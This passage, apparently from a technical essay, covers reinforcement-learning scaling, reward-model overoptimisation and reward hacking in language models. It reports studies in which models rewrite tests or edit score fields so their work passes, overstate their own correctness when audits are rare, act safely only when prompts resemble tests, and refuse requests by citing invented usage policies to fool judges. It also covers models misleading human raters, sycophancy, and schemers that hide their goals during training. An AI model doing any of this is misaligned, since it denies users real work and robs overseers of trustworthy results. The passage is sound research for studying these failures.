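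A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay cited CoinRun as evidence that training is less risky than the counting argument suggests. Agents learned to seek the coin when it was moved in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, although countless stranger policies would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes replies that a CoinRun agent is far too simple to scheme. For a model that can plan and knows it is in training, almost any long-term goal fits every training episode, because doing what training rewards serves that goal. Better data would therefore expose an agent that merely runs to the right, but not a competent schemer.

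Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a goal stored separately from its behaviour, which training could swap for another. They think a goal is a summary of behaviour, and that training needs only to produce good behaviour in the situations a model is likely to meet. However, training tests a model only in the situations it includes, and the worry about scheming is about how the model behaves in other situations.

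Experiments on implicit bias bear indirectly on this dispute. Hubinger cites research in which gradient descent was about as likely to find a particular solution as random sampling from the weight settings that fit the data. This supports counting weight settings, but it concerns networks that start from random weights. RLHF starts from a pretrained model, where the starting probabilities matter more than the number of alternatives. If a thousand other methods of solving the equation together made up 1% of the base model's responses, they would outnumber factoring and the formula by 500 to 1. Training with a KL penalty close to zero would still leave them with only about 1% of responses.

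That weakens any argument that infers the likely result of RLHF directly from the number of possible goals, but it doesn't show that the result will be honest. The ratios in Cheng and colleagues' theorem compare different responses or strategies, whereas a schemer and a well-meaning model can give identical responses to every training prompt. With frozen features, the starting model and the changes on the training prompts fully determine behaviour on new prompts. A real network can reach the same training behaviour through different internal changes, which may lead to different behaviour on new prompts.

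Shenfeld and colleagues measured closeness to the base model as an average over prompts from the new task, and a model that behaved differently on one prompt in a million would barely change that average. They also trained their language models with reinforcement learning for only one pass through the data. Longer runs that repeatedly replace the reference policy can move much further from the base model, so closeness in short runs is weaker evidence about these longer runs.

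## What more compute buys

Reinforcement learning used to take only a small share of the compute that went into a language model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for it, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the compute for the model's pretraining. Lambert gives figures for three models that show how quickly this changed:

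| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

The ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while generating text. The three developers also used different chips, so hours are not equivalent across rows.

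*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection AI emphasised the intensive reinforcement learning used to train Beam, its first open model, which has 501 billion parameters. The run used 10,500 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. If a policy gave some kind of response once in a million attempts, whatever the prompt, R1-Zero's run would have sampled it about five times and Beam's about a hundred times. The response could be a clever proof technique or a way of cheating the checker. Each task gets far fewer attempts than the whole run. If 100 million rollouts were spread evenly over a million tasks, each task would get only a hundred.

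PyTorchKR's *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a Korean-language summary of Reflection's announcement, notes that Beam's performance kept rising as its reinforcement learning run used more compute. But Beam trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of the nine tests in Reflection's own comparison, so a lot of reinforcement learning compute doesn't make up for every other difference between models.

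### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves as training proceeds. After $C$ GPU-hours, the pass rate is

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the curve has the S shape of a sigmoid.

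With invented values of 0.20 for the start, 0.61 for the ceiling and 10,000 GPU-hours for the midpoint, the curve gives:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

When $B$ is 1, the tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 17 percentage points, and the next tenfold increase adds only about three.

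The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model and automatically checked mathematics problems. Its largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run, leaving out the earliest stage, predicted a maximum pass rate of 0.645, and the rate levelled off at about 0.65. Such predictions depend heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, fitted the same half of the run but predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

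The fitted ceiling can be lower than the score of the optimal policy. In these runs, one program generated the rollouts and another computed the updates. Both used the same weights, but they rounded numbers differently and so computed slightly different probabilities for each token. The updates depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes training sensitive to small errors. When Khatri and colleagues had both programs compute the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The prompts, the rewards and the size of the network stayed the same, so the best possible policy was practically the same too. The earlier curve was levelling off well below what the network could do, and on its own it could have led someone to conclude wrongly that more reinforcement learning would not help.

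The new figure isn't the optimum either. There was no KL penalty, so the objective favours a policy that solves every training problem, and other changes raised the ceiling further:

| Recipe | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Final recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
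| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so the differences in the table are larger than the noise. Bigger batches and longer responses both raised the ceiling, but with them the model needed over four times as much compute to make half its gain. A team with a small compute budget would do better with the lower-ceiling settings.

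A fitted ceiling is a property of the whole recipe, so the effect of any one change also depends on the others. When Khatri and colleagues later removed the precision fix from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model reached nearly the same ceiling, although the fix still helped the larger model.

The best algorithm can also change with the compute budget. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 runs. PPO's extra network, which predicts rewards, makes updates less noisy but introduces its own errors. Larger batches also reduce noise, so the network becomes less useful as batches grow. In tasks where a language model operated a computer terminal, PPO led with 128 rollouts per batch and GRPO had caught up by 2,048, though each setting had only one run. Overall, PPO's extra network was worth its compute mainly when the budget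 was small.

All the language-model runs in both studies used automatic checks. The pass rate on these checks must level off because it can't exceed 1, but a reward model's scores can keep rising while the true quality of responses falls.

### Straight lines over short distances

Many runs end long before the curve levels off, and over a short stretch a sigmoid looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore often use a simpler law:

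$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and each tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ to the pass rate. In the invented example with $B=1$, a straight line through the midpoint has a slope of about 0.24. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts a pass rate of 0.476 and the sigmoid predicts 0.473. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts 0.64 and the sigmoid 0.57. The line exceeds 100% at about 3.3 million GPU-hours.

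Cheng and colleagues tested how far such predictions hold. They fitted both laws, the straight line and the sigmoid, to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, but afterwards the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off more like the sigmoid. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning, so a smooth curve on the training subject is weak evidence of how other abilities will develop.

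They also prove that both laws approximate training in their simplified model of strategy choice. The proof covers only a limited range, measured by how much the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises, and the possible error grows with the square of that rise. For a rise of up to 30 percentage points, the error stays below 1%. This explains why the curves fit so well, but it doesn't justify trusting forecasts ten or a hundred times beyond the data.

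### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects the returns to reinforcement learning. They pretrained small language models on records of human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

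The pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, turned out to predict the pass rate after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 in strength at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. The joint law combines the two effects:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}(C_{\text{RL}}/C_{\text{ref}})$$

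where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute for reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the pass rate at the reference amount of compute, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-pretrained model reaches 0.50 at the reference amount of compute and gains 0.10 per tenfold increase, while a weaker model reaches 0.40 and gains 0.06. The stronger model needs a tenth of the reference compute to reach 0.40. The weaker model would need about 46 times the reference compute to reach 0.50, if it kept gaining at the same rate.

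Pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for a fixed compute budget, so there is a best way to divide it. Shen and colleagues found that nearly all of a small budget should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning gained little from a weak starting model. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When they also used the joint law to choose the model size, the share rose from about 20% to 28%. These shares are measured in arithmetic operations, so they aren't directly comparable with Lambert's GPU-hours, but the increase matches the industry's shift towards reinforcement learning.

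The extra reinforcement learning mostly improved accuracy on single attempts. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it further. The changes in individual moves suggest why. On easy puzzles, training mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely, even though the checker never rewarded a wrong solution.

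Chess models with at most a billion parameters are very different from an AI assistant. But Shen and colleagues found the same two relationships in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from a single pretraining run. They did not test how best to divide the budget for that model, and nobody has established a comparable law for training with a reward model.

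### How much information a reward carries

A separate argument for expecting little from reinforcement learning starts from the amount of information in each reward. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when successes and failures are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

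*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, applies this limit of one bit per attempt to real runs. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. If reinforcement learning absorbs so little information, a small number of weights should be able to hold it. The researchers tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. With only 3 million added weights, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned mathematics as well as it did when they trained all its weights.

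The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two kinds of training in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Each token of pretraining text provides up to 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 later on, when the model can predict most of the text. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in a single pass or fail, and a long task for an AI agent may take a million tokens. Ord estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. *bits per sample*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, splits the comparison into two factors:

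$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{operation}}=\frac{\text{samples}}{\text{operation}}\times\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

For most of a reinforcement learning run, each sample takes a lot of computation, and most samples provide almost no information because successes are rare.

The second factor is the coverage problem in another form. Singling out a response that the policy gives once in a billion attempts takes only about 30 bits, since $2^{30}$ is roughly a billion. But each attempt provides about 0.00000003 bits on average, so collecting 30 bits takes about a billion attempts.

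Ord calls these figures upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A reward with partial credit can carry more than one bit, and some information is far more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty web comment rarely is. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can still produce great depth in the tasks developers choose, but with less breadth than pretraining gave.

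*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, extends the point about relevance to explain why reinforcement learning often turns a model that can barely do a task into one that nearly always succeeds, within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It argues that nearly all the information in the reward concerns the task, whereas most of the information in text concerns details that don't affect success. As evidence, it mentions that imitating a model's own successful attempts works less well than policy gradient methods, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

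On this view, reinforcement learning works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the base model already does, and it could not teach a language from scratch. That is why developers add mid-training, which continues pretraining on examples close to the eventual tasks. This raises the initial success rate and leaves less to learn from rewards. A small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, so learning only a few bits is poor evidence that a model's behaviour will stay mostly the same. The essay also assumes that the reward is correct. With a faulty reward, the same few bits could make a model habitually flattering, since any base model's training data contains plenty of flattery.

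RLHF is also limited by how much information labelers provide. A reward model's score can carry several bits, but those bits describe the reward model, which learned from labelers only through their comparisons. Ranking nine responses provides at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT contained at most about 610,000 bits, and far fewer in practice because labelers often disagreed.

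### Compute after training

Compute can also improve a model's results after training ends, most simply through best-of-N sampling. In an earlier example, a base model solved a task once in a million attempts, and the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ solved it 2.2% of the time. With 200 samples from that policy and a reliable checker to pick out a correct one, the success rate would be about 99%. So even the policy that exactly maximises the training objective doesn't limit what people can get from a model.

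Letting a model reason for longer can have a similar effect without an outside checker. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model keeps improving when it uses more compute on a task than it ever used on one in training. A model whose training attempts almost all stayed under 100,000 tokens might stop improving at that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls the second outcome compute extrapolation. Tillman thinks early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, stopped improving at about their training length, and that AI companies learned to get past this limit only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some subjects. Those subjects likely include mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress partway through a task.

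Tillman describes the effect with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of the training length at which improvement stops. The slope is the improvement beyond the training length divided by the improvement that the earlier trend predicts. If a model solves 60% of tasks at its training length, and the trend predicts 80% with a hundred times as much compute but the model only reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5. Outsiders can seldom measure either number, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

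A model keeps generating responses after training. A response with a probability of one in a billion has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 million training rollouts, but would appear about ten times in ten billion responses to users.

A training budget therefore limits which attempts the reward can shape, but the model can still make other attempts later. A model that works on a task for twenty times its training length acts in situations that no reward scored, where it may find a better proof or a more elaborate way to cheat. Tillman warns that this makes testing for dangerous abilities much harder, since a model that fails a test at one level of compute may pass it at a higher one.

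## How soon training exploits faults in the reward

A finite training run protects people from a faulty reward only if it ends before exploiting the fault becomes common. In several recent experiments, exploitation became common in a few hundred steps or fewer, well within an ordinary training budget.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard training or selection has pushed a policy towards higher reward, and researchers usually measure it by the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula. Suppose a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses score lower than a given response. Returning the best of $n$ samples multiplies that response's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns gives

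$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

as long as no two responses tie. The result is about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n=60{,}000$, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, and researchers estimate its KL divergence from samples.

### A peak in the true reward

Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

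As the pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of the runs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

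The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$:

| Samples | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

At about 24 million samples the true score would be back at zero, the level of the starting policy.

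One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the curve neatly, though. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly above that of "A sponge".

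Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, a reward model may go on favouring length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the true score, though by less than the proxy score.

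Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

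### What later work changed

Performance also peaks and then declines with methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods' win rates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

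The true reward doesn't always follow this curve, however. In experiments with best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it sometimes fell as soon as sampling increased, so even a little optimisation did harm. In other cases it dipped or stayed flat, then recovered at large sample counts.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, people have made $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The gain over the reference policy at KL divergence $K$ is then at most

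$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data can't distinguish the rest from average ones. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this limit. With $p=1$, this happens at a KL divergence of 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

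Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the law remains untested on policies that change during training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and their results cast doubt on the gold model itself. They used ratings from their gold model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller language models as judges. Training policies with judges that scored immediately produced the familiar pattern of rising training reward and falling gold score. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the gold model also rated very highly.

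Those policies had learned to deceive it by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge in a public benchmark, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against such outputs to the judges' instructions. In such an experiment, a gold score that never peaks can mean either that the policy is good or that it has found a fault the gold model shares.

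Larger policies may hack less, at least with some rewards. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images, using an automatic reward that favoured refusals. The share of responses that hacked the reward fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But a stronger model judged 54.9% of the largest model's responses to be worse than its responses before reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for agreement with a reference answer reduced hacking at every size.

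### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence, so they compare its effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a KL penalty either.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained summarisation models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Every model overoptimised when they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, even at a learning rate where training with the penalty works well. The amount of KL divergence that training needed differed between models, so no single limit was safe for all of them. They ran each setting only once.

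The KL penalty does not correct faults in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as optimising the same wrong objective over a smaller set of policies. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of a reward error on the optimal policy grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

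Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that, before training, a response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that these extreme scores are all mistakes. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Using scores above a million, it needs only one such response in 100,000 for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the responses become no more useful.

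Finite sampling blocks the most extreme versions of this failure. Scores above a million would occur once in a trillion responses, so a run with 100 million rollouts would almost certainly miss them, but it would contain about a hundred scores above 1,000. A limited budget thus caps the size of the errors that training can find by chance, but training can still exploit large errors below that cap.

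The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, seemed to have light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens that the larger model overrated. Producing the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They prove that if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty improves the optimal policy without limit. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

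### Stopping before the peak

Engineers can deliberately limit training by ending a run while the true reward is still rising, which is called early stopping. This doesn't require a better reward model, but engineers need some way to recognise the peak in true reward, because they can't detect it from the proxy score.

A growing policy gradient may signal that training has begun to exploit faults in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model on school-level mathematics with another language model as the judge. The gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. Penalising large gradients worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model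 judges. The theory behind the method covers only faults that give one response a much higher score than similar ones, so a policy trained this way could still exploit a reward model that overrates a whole style of answer.

The direction of the updates may be another signal of reward hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main directions of weight change shifted far more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to the directions seen in clean runs delayed hacking.

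A third option is to pause training, collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ such rounds, instead of one, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. They assume, but did not test, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Early stopping also cuts off useful learning along with the harmful kind. And because the peak is an average, some faults may be fully exploited by the time the average turns down, if gains elsewhere outweigh the damage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from a released product, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic after an update in April 2025. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful".

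### Predicting when hacking takes over

Researchers can count hacks directly on automatically checked tasks. The largest such study, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026), trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs, which produced more than 19 million rollouts.

The tasks had two deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt mentioned that run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not include the function, so a model could write its own lenient version. In the other, the prompt included a few example tests, and code that passed only those tests earned the same reward as a real solution. The onset of hacking was defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

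Deng and colleagues found that, in some cases, onset came later in models that had hacked more often before training. Onset also varied considerably between repeated runs with identical settings, so they describe it as a distribution rather than a single number.

Using more rollouts per prompt made reward hacking start earlier. A standard step used 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, or 256 in total. If each rollout has a one in a thousand chance of containing a particular hack, the hack has a 23% chance of appearing in such a step. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance rises to 64%. The extra rollouts helped models find rare hacks, just as they helped a model find rare correct answers in the experiments on stalled learning.

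Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common way to speed up learning, than it did with many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. Suppose a model hacks 0.1% of the time on every problem, and a hack earns the same reward as a correct solution. On an easy problem that the model solves 20% of the time, correct solutions are 200 times as common as hacks, so policy gradient mostly reinforces correct solutions. On a hard problem that the model solves 0.01% of the time, hacks are ten times as common as correct solutions and are reinforced more.

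To compare training recipes without running them all, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each prompt, it tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or anything else. At every step it draws simulated rollouts and updates the probabilities, including those for other prompts, following patterns learned from earlier real runs. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger model under eight recipes. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe, because individual runs vary so much. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had zero error in both averages, presumably because its runs ended before hacking took over. Without it, the errors would be about 13% and 27%.

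They then used the simulator to choose four promising prompt orders and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, so the model could train nearly twice as long before hacking dominated. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The new orders didn't remove the loopholes and only delayed their exploitation, but that delay may be enough for a developer who plans to stop at a fixed number of steps.

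### Hacks that come from earlier training

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions, which can contain hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of such hacks with an arithmetic game in which the model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. The model submitted both a solution file and the file that tested the solution. It could cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test to always pass.

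Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a standard way to clean such data. This filter doesn't remove solutions that pass by cheating. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks of this kind.

Of eight models that started reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on the contaminated data, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game. After that fine-tuning, models still almost never cheated at first, but most began to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, eventually cheated over 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated despite the same fine-tuning, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

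A further experiment kept the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and varied the proportion of hacks. Cheating started earlier at 10% or 20% than at 5%. The examples also affected how the models cheated. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rewrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target. Testing these models before reinforcement learning would have revealed almost nothing, since their hacking rates were close to zero.

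Other exploits need no seeding. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models in four "vulnerability games". An article about the work, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, describes them:

- Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to behave safely only when the style resembled a test.
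- Models graded their own answers, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, they claimed to be correct regardless of the truth.
- The reward for a summary was its word overlap with a reference text. Models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful.
- Models submitted code in a file that also contained a score field, and learned to edit the score.

According to IBM Research, models found the exploits in the first two games by chance, and the reward then amplified them. With word overlap, exploiting the metric increased the reward from the start, so even a short run would not have ended before the exploit became rewarding. Performance on the intended task sometimes held steady or even improved while the exploit spread, so an early-stopping rule based on task performance would miss it. Some exploits also carried over to other tasks, though this transfer was limited, according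 to the ICML abstract.

### Convincing the human judge

Training can also exploit the weaknesses of the people who compare responses in RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF taught models to persuade human evaluators of wrong answers, in question answering and in programming. In a control experiment, the researchers trained the models again with a reward for actual correctness, such as passing every unit test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. The researchers conclude that the persuasiveness came from the imperfect training reward, because reinforcement learning with a correct reward had fewer side effects.

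Later work has examined related effects rather than repeating this experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

This kind of fault makes early stopping especially difficult. If the policy has learned to fool the same sort of people who decide when to stop training, their ratings will still be rising after the true quality has started to fall. Finding the peak in true quality would require checks that don't depend on their impressions, such as unit tests or experts with plenty of time.

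### Simple exploits and elaborate ones

Crude exploits, such as padding an answer or returning a fixed value to pass a test, take only a few tokens, and base models already produce them sometimes. On hard tasks, these exploits are often easier to find than correct solutions, so a model trained with too few rollouts can learn to exploit the reward without learning to solve the task.

Finite training gives more protection against a long deception that is rewarded only when complete, but less if the base model can already produce the parts or the reward gives partial credit. The fake refusals that deceived gpt-oss-120b have three coordinated parts, which might be hard to find by chance if chat models could not already refuse, cite a policy and assess an answer. The judges also scored responses from 0 to 9, so a partly convincing refusal could score higher than a poor attempt at the task. Liu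 and colleagues trained for at most 1,200 steps.

More capable models have more such parts to combine. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Yao and colleagues' larger models hacked less, but the reward in that study had a fixed and rather crude fault. A stronger model may rely less on crude exploits because it can do the task, and still be better at finding subtle ones.

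### What hacking shows about a model's aims

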